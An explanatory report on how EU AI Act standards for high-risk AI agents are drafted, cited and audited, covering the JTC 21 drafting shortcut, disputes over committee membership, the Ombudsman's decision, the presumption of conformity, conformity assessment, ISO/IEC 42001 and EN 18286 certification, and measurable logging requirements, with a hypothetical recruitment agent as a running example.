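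CEN-CENELEC defended the package as an exceptional, temporary way to balance speed with inclusiveness. It had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses. The working groups would still see each draft, and the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. CEN-CENELEC also argued that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation in the history of European AI standardisation.

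There is a reasonable case for the drafting group, because most of the delay builds up before the enquiry and a few people can usually settle the wording of a clause faster than a large working group. National bodies can still vote against the result at the enquiry. But a delegation that does so over one clause helps to delay a standard that is already late, so many will accept the text.

Skipping the formal vote is harder to justify, mainly because it also skips the revision that comes before the vote. Suppose a draft on approval records allows a manager to approve rejections in batches of fifty. During the enquiry, a trade union points out that nobody can judge fifty applicants with one click. In the ordinary procedure, the working group considers the comment and can change the clause before the final vote. Under the shortcut, if enough national bodies vote in favour, the clause is published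 unchanged and the union has to wait for the next version. Until then, if the Commission cites the standard, a company that approves rejections in batches can use it to show that it meets the law.

Hurrying a standard does the most harm to people outside the committee. A large AI vendor with an expert in the drafting group can influence the text before the enquiry, but a rejected job applicant, or a small company without an expert in JTC 21, usually first sees the draft when the enquiry opens.

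The shortcut also gives agents more time to develop in ways the standard doesn't cover, because without a revision after the enquiry, the content is fixed when the enquiry opens. If CEN-CENELEC used the shortcut for prEN 18229-1, the published standard would contain the text of 28 May 2026, even if commenters had pointed out a new kind of agent action that it didn't cover. Publishing sooner would not make the high-risk requirements apply earlier.

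Skipping the revision and the formal vote probably saves only a modest amount of time. For EN 18286, the enquiry, revision and vote together took just over seven months, so skipping the last two would have saved less than that. The draft of prEN 18229-1 was delayed twice as long before its enquiry began. EN 18286 does not seem to have used the shortcut, since its catalogue record includes the close of a formal approval vote. That vote closed almost six months before the due date in the catalogue, so a standard can move quickly through the ordinary stages once its text is ready.

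The package has not met its target. In late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only AI Act standard the Commission had cited. The others were in development, including prEN 18228, on risk management. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it with the logging draft.

### Who sits in JTC 21

The argument over speed added to an older one over who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports this finding and lists 23 members (16%) from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society.

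The Commission cites a different count, based on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent to experts in March 2025. It asked about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may not be as far apart as they look. A consultant who works alone could call herself independent in a questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory could put her under consultancies. Answering the questionnaire was also voluntary, and experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to respond. Outsiders cannot check experts' affiliations on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, which shows only which national body appointed each expert. Commission officials told Corporate Europe Observatory that they held no documents on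 them either.

The number of participants is an imperfect guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment standards. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. The EU funds all four to take part in standardisation on all subjects, with average yearly grants ranging from €366,000 for the trade union confederation to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. They still find the length of the process and the cost of attending a problem. A faster process could help them, provided they still have a chance to change the text.

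Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups to CEN-CENELEC, which would have to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents. Consultants would have to name their clients. The Commission replied that the expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would shut out companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the work requires. It also considers companies' active role reasonable because they are the main users of the standards.

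That reply is persuasive about conflicts of interest but weaker about disclosure. A vendor's engineer could keep her seat even if her employer were made public. The Commission objects to disclosure for a different reason. It says that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that sell their standards, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. The two organisations' rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work. A code of conduct also asks experts not to reveal without consent who said what, beyond what the official minutes contain. Some confidentiality may help a committee reach agreement, since an engineer can concede a point more easily if her employer's competitors cannot quote her.

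### The Ombudsman's decision

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She can investigate the Commission but not CEN-CENELEC, so the case concerned whether the Commission had supervised the process properly.

The main legal question was how much the public may see before a standard is finished. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards it has already cited, and so not drafts or minutes. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures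 transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She arranged for her staff to question Commission officials about what the Commission could require of the standards bodies.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision, reports that she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

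The decision offers the Commission encouragement and suggestions but makes no finding against it, so the Commission is free to continue as before. Greater openness would help auditors as well as campaigners. If two auditors disagree about whether a batch approval counts as an approval, the committee's minutes might show that the experts discussed batches and meant to exclude them. Under CEN-CENELEC's current rules, an auditor from outside the process cannot read those minutes.

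## How following a standard counts as obeying the law

No law requires the supplier of the employer's recruitment agent to follow a European standard. But if the supplier follows one that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that the agent meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Because of this rule, called the presumption of conformity, a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" can affect companies and job applicants who had no part in choosing it.

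### From a legal requirement to a presumption

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have regulated many products by putting "essential requirements" into legislation and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. Regulation 1025/2012 sets out how the Commission and those bodies work together.

Lawmakers first set the logging requirement in Article 12 of the AI Act. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it functioned to a degree appropriate to its purpose. The vague word "appropriate" is already in the law, and Article 12 does not list the fields that a recruitment agent's log entries should contain.

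Next, the Commission asks for a standard under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012. According to the Commission's FAQ, its request on AI covers ten subjects, including logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months.

JTC 21 then writes the standard and adds Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. Suppose the approval-records standard has one clause on the contents of a log entry and another on training the people who approve rejections. If Annex ZA matches only the first clause to Article 12, following the second may be sensible but creates no presumption that the logging requirement is met. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, labels its Annex ZA "informative", so the annex adds no requirements of its own.

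Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether the finished text fulfils the request and gives the level of protection the law requires. For many other laws it can hire outside consultants to do this, but for the AI Act it uses its own staff. Seven of its officials also follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers. The Commission told the Ombudsman that their presence helps it find problems early. When it relied on consultants, problems often came to light only when a standard was ready for citation, and the committee had to revise it.

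If the assessment is positive, the Commission adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference, but not its text, in the Official Journal. The presumption begins with that publication. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, as it appears in RGPD's *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a provider can follow only part of a standard, but the presumption then extends only to the requirements covered by that part.

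### The limits of the presumption

The presumption can be rebutted, but it moves the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities. Suppose the recruitment agent's log follows a cited standard, but the committee never thought of delegation, so the log has no entry for the ranking request. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale, could argue that the agent breaks Article 12 because nobody can trace how it functioned. The authority would have to prove this. Without the presumption, the provider would have to show that its log was good enough.

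An authority could also argue that the supplier never followed the standard, in which case there is no presumption to rebut. Vague wording in the standard helps the supplier against this argument. The authority can check the log if the standard requires entries every 100 milliseconds, but if it requires "appropriate" detail, almost any supplier can claim to have followed it, and the authority has to argue about what the word means.

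The presumption is also limited to the AI Act. An applicant who sues for discrimination relies on other laws, and the court need not accept a conforming log as evidence that the rejection was fair. The employer, as deployer, has its own duties under the Act, including human oversight, and it does not fulfil them merely by buying an agent from a supplier that followed the standards.

A provider can ignore the standards, design its own log format and explain in its technical documentation how that format meets Article 12. A large provider with its own lawyers might prefer this if its existing logs are better than the standard requires. Following the standard will usually be cheaper for a small provider.

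An international standard gives no presumption of conformity without a citation. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has evidence that it manages AI carefully, but an authority need not presume that the company complies with the law. ISO/IEC 24970 will give no presumption until the Commission cites it, even if CEN and CENELEC adopt it as a European Standard. Codes of practice, such as the one for general-purpose AI models, don't give a presumption either, as the European Union confirmed in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus.

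### What the citation of EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard cited so far. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act that cites it as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Such a system consists of documented procedures for matters such as design, testing and keeping records.

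The citation leaves out Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A supplier that follows EN 18286 can show that it has a procedure for deciding what its agent logs, but it gets no presumption that the resulting log is adequate.

Even for Article 17, the legal effect is less certain than the citation suggests. Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. In the preamble to its amended request, the European Commission also described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. On a literal reading, then, Article 40 gives no presumption for the quality management requirements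 in Article 17.

There are good arguments against reading it so literally. The Commission asked for a standard on Article 17 and cited the result as a harmonised standard, which would have little point if the citation had no effect. In July 2026 lawmakers also added a paragraph to Article 40 that refers to a presumption of conformity with both Sections 2 and 3, but it concerns future standards for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and another product law. A court would probably try to give the citation some effect, but a careful supplier should keep evidence that it meets Article 17 itself as well as EN 18286.

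### Which agents the rules cover

The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or because its provider intends it for one of the uses the Act lists.

The recruitment agent is on the list because it filters applications and evaluates candidates. The Act exempts some systems in listed uses if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and show them to authorities on request. An agent that only converts CVs to a common layout might qualify. The Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, so an agent that ranks applicants from their personal data will not qualify.

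The supplier also cannot easily escape by splitting the work between agents. Mondaq reports that the Commission's draft classification guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The employer's agent and the ranking vendor's agent together largely decide who gets rejected, even if each vendor describes its product as only an assistant.

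A general coding agent usually falls outside the rules because its provider intends it to write and debug software, which is not on the list. Article 12 does not require it to keep a log, even if it works unsupervised for hours and has permission to delete a company's customer database. The same applies to most agents that shop or manage email. The list is based on a system's purpose rather than its autonomy, so a simple program that sorts CVs has to meet requirements that a far more autonomous coding agent does not.

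The same technology can come within the rules if its intended purpose changes. A coding agent sold to employers to evaluate their programmers' performance, for example, would be a tool for managing workers, which is a listed use. Under the draft guidelines, the provider's intended purpose determines whether the rules apply, even if no one has yet used the system that way, and the provider must assess that purpose before the system goes on sale.

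General office agents are harder to classify. If the employer has no recruitment software, it might ask such an agent to rank 400 applications, a use the vendor never intended. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, so the employer could become responsible for technical documentation and a conformity assessment. An employee can change an agent's purpose by typing one sentence, whereas changing the purpose of older software generally meant changing the product.

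The Digital Omnibus specifies that the original vendor must in such a case supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. A sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the evidence it needs to fulfil them.

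Where a supplier builds a high-risk agent from other companies' parts, Article 25 is more helpful to an auditor. The supplier must have a written agreement with each company whose AI system, tool or service it uses, specifying the information and technical access it needs to comply. The supplier of the recruitment agent could use this agreement to make the ranking vendor keep records and hand them over. A logging standard would give both companies a list of fields to put in the agreement. Free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

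### Who checks the system before it goes on sale

The provider of the recruitment agent assesses its own product, and no outside auditor has to examine it before the employer buys it. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires this procedure, called internal control, for every use on the high-risk list except biometrics. The provider checks its quality management system and examines its technical documentation against the requirements.

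Following harmonised standards doesn't change that procedure for a recruitment agent, but it does for a biometric system, such as one that identifies people from their faces. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards to show that its system meets the requirements can choose between internal control and a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body, unless it can rely on specifications from the Commission instead. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and then monitors the quality management system. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority replaces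 the notified body.

AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure in that product's own law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. Since July 2026, the AI Act has made clear that a manufacturer can keep this option for a product containing high-risk AI only if it has also applied harmonised standards or Commission specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. EN 18286 does not cover them, so such a manufacturer cannot assess its own product until the other standards are cited.

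| System | Who assesses it before sale | What following harmonised standards changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent, or another listed use outside biometrics | The provider | Adds a presumption; the procedure stays the same |
| Biometric system | A notified body, or the provider if it qualifies for internal control | Lets the provider choose internal control |
| Safety component of a product such as a medical device or toy | Depends on the product's own law | Can keep self-assessment available where that law allows it |
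| General coding agent | Nobody, under the high-risk rules | Nothing, because the requirements do not apply |

The Omnibus moved machinery out of this scheme. The Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the separate regulation on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can use AI Act standards to show they meet those requirements until machinery has its own AI standards.

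A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider might try to use this exception for an agent that saves notes to its memory, but the provider would have to describe in advance how those notes could change the agent's performance. Swapping in a new language model with unfamiliar abilities would be harder to defend as a planned change.

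Self-assessment makes precise standards more important. A notified body sees many companies' products and may come to interpret a vague clause consistently. The recruitment supplier interprets the clause on its own and has a commercial reason to prefer the easier reading. The Commission can amend the Act to require notified bodies for other listed uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies are available. It would need evidence from systems already in use, and that evidence depends partly on the quality of their logs.

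### When a standard is missing or inadequate

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection if it considers that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its citation of the standard.

Suppose the Commission had cited a standard that lets a manager approve rejections in batches of fifty. Germany could object that this does not amount to human oversight. The Commission might keep the citation but exclude the clause on batches. A supplier that relied on that clause would then lose the presumption on that point. The trade union that criticised the clause during the enquiry could not lodge the objection itself and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

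If no adequate standard exists, the European Commission can write its own rules, known as common specifications. *Article 41* sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard and not received a suitable one, because the standards bodies refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that departed from the request or did not adequately address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirement, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period.

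For logging, the missed deadline satisfies the first condition, but the second is debatable. The catalogue date for prEN 18229-1 allows a citation before the high-risk requirements apply, so the Commission could reasonably wait. If the draft were delayed by another year, waiting would be much harder to justify.

The Commission would have to consult an advisory forum and submit its specifications to a vote by member state representatives, but it would not need JTC 21's consensus. It could settle the argument over timestamps by specifying 100 milliseconds. A provider that followed the specifications would get the same kind of presumption as under a harmonised standard, while a provider that didn't follow them would have to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cited a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it would have to repeal its specifications.

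Lawmakers meant this power for rare use, though it looks like a good answer to slow or vague standards. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution". In February 2026, with the standards already late, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance could help a supplier interpret Article 12, but it would not give a presumption of conformity. To use the power, the Commission would also need people who understand agents' logs well enough to choose the figure, and many of those people work for the companies represented in JTC 21.

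### The courts and the legal status of standards

In 2016, the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14) that harmonised standards form part of EU law even though private organisations write them. The case came from a dispute over stone fill that had damaged a building in Ireland. An Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European Standard on such material, and the Court held that it could. If a cited logging standard required "appropriate accuracy" and parties disagreed about its meaning, the Court could therefore end up interpreting the committee's compromise wording.

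The Court relied partly on the Commission's role in starting, supervising and approving the work. The Commission responded by tightening its supervision. It revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for officials who check standards, and began to publish citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. Closer checks make it harder for a vague standard to gain legal effect, but they also give a committee more ways to fail at the last stage, which may add to the delay.

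The 2024 judgment on public access, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), followed from the same idea. The Commission had refused two non-profit organisations' request for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court ruled for the organisations, so a rejected applicant should be able to obtain a cited logging standard and find out which records the supplier claims to keep.

### Private committees and fundamental rights

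Corporate Europe Observatory based its complaint to the Ombudsman on these two judgments. It argued that if standards are part of the law, they should be written as openly and accountably as other laws, especially when they affect fundamental rights.

Suppose that in the paired applications described earlier, candidates with one sort of name lose out in 3% more of the pairs, and JTC 21 publishes a standard that accepts differences of up to 4%. If the Commission cited that standard, the supplier could claim a presumption that its system meets the requirement concerned. A committee of experts would in effect have decided how much unequal treatment is tolerable, and the public cannot look up most of those experts' names and employers.

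The Commission's main reply is that lawmakers have already made the important choices, and that standards only supply technical detail, which requires people who know the technology. The Commission checks the result, anyone can comment during the enquiry, and governments and the Parliament can object after citation. Companies can also meet the law in another way.

This defence is convincing when a committee chooses a date format or the fields of a log entry, but weaker for the 4% limit. The European Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements, but a tolerance for discrimination is both a technical figure and a judgement about rights. A formal objection comes only after the standard has gained legal effect. The freedom to ignore a standard also does little for the applicant, because the supplier decides whether to follow it.

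The Commission's checklist makes it difficult for committees to set a numerical limit on unequal treatment. Committees must not make arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting the law, but choosing any number means interpreting what the law allows. A rule that each log entry must identify the person who approved a rejection can meet both requirements.

A committee might respond by requiring the provider to choose its own limit, justify it and test against it. An auditor could check that the provider had done all three. But the provider would then decide how much unequal treatment to accept, which is harder to defend than leaving the decision to a committee with consumer and trade union representatives. If lawmakers want neither a company nor a standards committee to choose the limit, they have to put it in legislation or have the Commission set it in common specifications, which member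 states' representatives would at least have to vote on.

Some of these problems come from Regulation 1025/2012 itself, which the Commission evaluated in June 2025. The evaluation has not yet led to a new regulation, and in July 2026 lawmakers were still telling the Commission to make its next AI standardisation request under the 2012 text. A revised regulation could expressly empower the Commission to make standards bodies publish their minutes and their experts' affiliations.

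## Auditing the organisation instead of the agent

The standards that committees finished first give auditors more to check about how a company is run than about its agent. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from July, gives three standards as published: ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 on the bodies that certify them, and EN 18286 on quality management. Europe also had a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but standards on AI logging, AI testing and the reporting of AI incidents were still in development.

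One reason is that part of the text already existed. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure, clause titles and core definitions as ISO's other management system standards, so SC 42 had less to agree on. A management system standard also lets each company choose its own figures, which avoids many arguments like the one over timestamps.

### What the two standards require

Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, so both the employer and the supplier of its recruitment agent could hold a certificate. Each would have to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and check regularly that its arrangements work. It would also choose controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, such as having a person approve each rejection. An annex lists reference controls, and the organisation records which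 ones it needs in a "statement of applicability" and justifies leaving out the rest.

The organisation decides much of the substance, including the boundaries of its management system and the criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It also determines in which phases of a system's life to keep event logs, though the control, as Aviso Consultancy reproduces it, requires them "at the minimum when the AI system is in use". That wording doesn't specify which events to log, what each entry must show or how precise the times must be. The University of Edinburgh's lecture *Implementation of 42001* makes the same point about all the life-cycle controls, which place requirements on the process but "leave many details undefined". A supplier could even leave out the logging control if it could justify doing so, though an auditor should be hard to persuade if the agent rejects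 job applicants.

CEN-CENELEC notes that EN 18286 applies only to providers, but in any sector. Its purpose is also narrower. In the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), "quality" means meeting the legal requirements, whereas in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, it includes what customers expect. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 also differ on risk, which is partly why the Commission wanted a separate text and has cited only EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, so losing a large customer is as much a risk as rejecting someone unfairly. EN 18286 requires risk management that protects health, safety and fundamental rights.

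The enquiry draft, whose wording CEN-CENELEC could still revise before publication, is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 in several places. The provider must:

- translate the law into requirements for each AI system that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify;
- write reproducible test procedures, with numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results;
- make each version of a system identifiable and link it to its documentation;
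- keep components and services from other companies, such as the ranking vendor's agent, within the control of its quality management system;
- report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten if someone has died and 15 in other cases.

The draft is hardly more precise about logs than the international standard. It requires the provider to capture relevant data "as appropriate" and refers readers to ISO/IEC 24970 for more.

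### Who can certify a company

The AI Act lets the recruitment supplier assess itself, so the supplier would hire a certification body only by choice, perhaps because large employers ask for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets the conditions for certifying a company against ISO/IEC 42001.

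An auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI. Auditors must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and either ten days of auditing or three full management system audits in the past five years. The team as a whole must understand the client's technology and business. ISO/IEC gives image recognition and language processing as examples of technical fields. The certification body decides whether an audit of an agent supplier needs someone who can read the harness's records.

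Several rules protect the auditor's independence. A certification body cannot advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and cannot carry out their internal audits under another name. It cannot outsource the certification work either.

A client can still withhold evidence. Before the audit, the certification body asks whether any records, source code or raw data are too confidential to show. If it concludes that it can audit the management system adequately without them, the audit goes ahead. The recruitment supplier might well hold back its agent's logs, which contain applicants' personal data, and an auditor concerned mainly with procedures might accept that.

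### An audit of the recruitment supplier

Suppose the supplier applies for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 and asks the same auditors to assess its compliance with EN 18286. The auditors first read the main documents to see whether the supplier is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the documents. A nonconformity can be a breach of the standard or of the supplier's own procedures.

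| What the auditor samples | What conforms | What would be a nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and statement of applicability | The scope includes the recruitment agent, and the supplier justifies every control it leaves out | The supplier drops the logging control without giving a reason |
| Test plan and results | The plan accepts a difference of up to 4% between the paired applications, and the test found 3% | The plan has no limit, or nobody kept the results |
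| Records of changes to the agent | A named person reviewed each new language model before release | The supplier released a model without the review its procedure requires |
| File on the ranking vendor | The supplier chose the vendor by written criteria and monitors its performance | Nobody has looked at the vendor's performance since signing the contract |
| Complaints and incidents | Staff investigated each complaint and recorded the outcome | A complaint about discrimination has no investigation on file |

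Sampling suits this kind of audit because it is better at finding repeated failures than single lapses. Suppose the supplier changed the agent's language model 12 times in a year and the auditor picks four of the changes at random. If the supplier skipped the review for one change, the auditor has a one-in-three chance of finding it. If it skipped three, the chance of finding at least one is about 75%. If the auditor finds a failure, the supplier has to correct it, look for its cause, check for similar failures elsewhere and keep evidence of what it did.

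EN 18286 lets the provider set the limit, which weakens the test plan as a safeguard. A more careful competitor with a limit of 2% would have to act on the same 3% result. The draft requires test plans to follow best practice, but until a test standard for recruitment agents exists, two auditors could disagree about what that is.

None of the records in the table has to be about the applicant who came 212th. EN 18286 requires the provider to use the same quality management documents for all its AI systems and to keep separate technical documentation for each one. An auditor might open a log only to confirm that the supplier has switched logging on. The certificate covers the supplier's management, so it would still be valid if the agent had rejected the applicant for a bad reason.

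ISO/IEC requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A supplier can advertise a certified management system, but the certificate gives it no right to put a mark on the agent. An employer comparing two vendors' websites could easily miss this distinction. The employer should also read the certificate's scope, because a supplier could certify the department that makes its payroll software and leave out the one that makes the recruitment agent.

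An audit of the organisation sometimes leads to the agent's conduct. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit team must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. If the auditor finds the applicant's complaint in the file, they might trace it to a model change that nobody reviewed. They would still need the agent's log to find the step at which the agent went wrong. Certification can also support a later product check, since ISO/IEC allows a product certification scheme to use the AI management certificate to avoid repeating work.

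### Whether certification changes what companies do

Companies have used ISO 9001 and its environmental counterpart, ISO 14001, for decades, so researchers can compare certified companies with others. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business, and among the survivors, sales, employment and earnings grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching makes the comparison fairer, though managers who seek certification may differ from others in ways the data don't show.

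There is also evidence that a process standard can improve legal compliance. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined more than 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. They suggest that the standard's reputation motivated facilities to take costly steps. This is encouraging for AI, but the parallel is incomplete because regulators already enforced the pollution rules these facilities had to meet.

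Such averages combine companies that changed their work with companies that mostly prepared paperwork for the auditor. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, surveyed certified companies in China to separate the two. Companies implemented the ISO 9000 quality standards more seriously when their customers cared about this, monitored them and were likely to punish failure. Similarly, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* that facilities certified to ISO 14001 had better environmental performance if they implemented the standard well than if they implemented it poorly. An employer therefore learns less from the recruitment supplier's certificate than from asking to see the supplier's last three reviews of model changes, for instance.

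The strongest evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent technical staff repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

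Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangements made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial does not show how much each one contributed.

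In AI certification, a company normally chooses and pays its certification body, the same arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such bodies, describes this income as a potential threat to impartiality. The ban on consulting in ISO/IEC 42006 removes one source of pressure, but an auditor who finds too many nonconformities can still lose the client. *Monitoring global supply chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) reports signs of the same problem in audits of factory working conditions, where auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did.

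Regulators or the bodies that accredit certifiers could copy much of the Gujarat reform without waiting for a new technical standard. They could assign auditors to AI companies, collect the fees centrally and send a second team to repeat part of each audit. Repeating the measurements would be harder. In Gujarat, the technical staff could return to a chimney and measure its emissions. A second team at the recruitment supplier could reread the test plan and recount the reviews of model changes, which would expose a careless or dishonest auditor. But to check how the agent had treated applicants, the team would need detailed logs or a test that gives consistent results, and neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor EN 18286 specifies what the logs must contain or how the test should be designed.

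### What process standards do well

A rule about how a company works can outlast the technology the company uses. ISO published the first edition of ISO 9001 in 1987, and companies now apply the standard to products that did not exist then. The duty to review a new language model before release applies however capable the model is. The supplier has to update its tests as agents improve, but the committee doesn't have to revise the standard each time.

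Process standards can also turn vague duties into precise ones. EN 18286 lets the supplier decide who reviews a new model. If the supplier's procedure requires the head of testing to sign a review before release, two auditors are likely to agree on whether she did. The supplier could choose an easy rule, but it has to write the rule down, and an authority can ask to see it and criticise it.

The other advantage is that someone has to answer for the agent. The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to define responsibilities and decision-making authority for every AI system its quality management covers, and to make a specific role accountable for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls. In a company where one team chooses the language model, another writes the harness and a third buys in the ranking service, each could otherwise blame the others for a bad rejection. The provider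 can outsource work, but CEN-CENELEC still holds it responsible for ensuring that the work complies. A supplier that buys in the ranking must therefore have someone whose job includes finding out how the ranking vendor's agent placed the applicant 212th.

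## What makes an audit requirement measurable

The ISO and IEC drafting rules, *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2*, already let a committee include a requirement only if someone can verify it objectively. They rule out subjective wording such as "sufficiently strong" or "appropriate accuracy". A committee also may not specify how reliable a product must be, or how long it must last, unless a known test can confirm the claim in a reasonably short time, even if the manufacturer offers a guarantee.

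A committee can follow this rule while leaving each company to choose its own figures, as management system standards do. "The provider shall determine an appropriate accuracy and document its reasons" meets the rule because an auditor can ask for the document.

### The parts of a measurable requirement

The committee has to make more of the decisions if auditors will be judging the agent itself. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the final draft of a guide for writers of standards that others will use in assessments, separates requirements for the thing being assessed from test methods and from rules for carrying out the assessment. The table divides these further, using a possible requirement for the recruitment agent's log as an example.

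| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | The agent and its harness, in the version the employer uses |
| Property | The share of the agent's outgoing actions that have an entry in its log |
| Measurement method | Match the log against the records of the mail server, the background-check service and the ranking vendor for 30 days |
| Threshold | At least 99.9% for each type of action |
| Evidence | A copy of the log, the three outside records and the program that matched them |
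| Agreement between auditors | Two auditors with the same evidence reach the same finding in at least 95% of cases |

A requirement that a log capture 99.9% of an agent's actions also needs to specify how to measure that percentage. Otherwise, a supplier could meet it by comparing the log with its own list of what the agent did, which may come from the same software and have the same gaps.

The last row describes the requirement more than the agent. A committee could measure agreement among auditors before publication by giving several of them the draft and the same logs.

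### Measuring a log

The measures below are simple ratios that a committee could adopt. All the results are invented.

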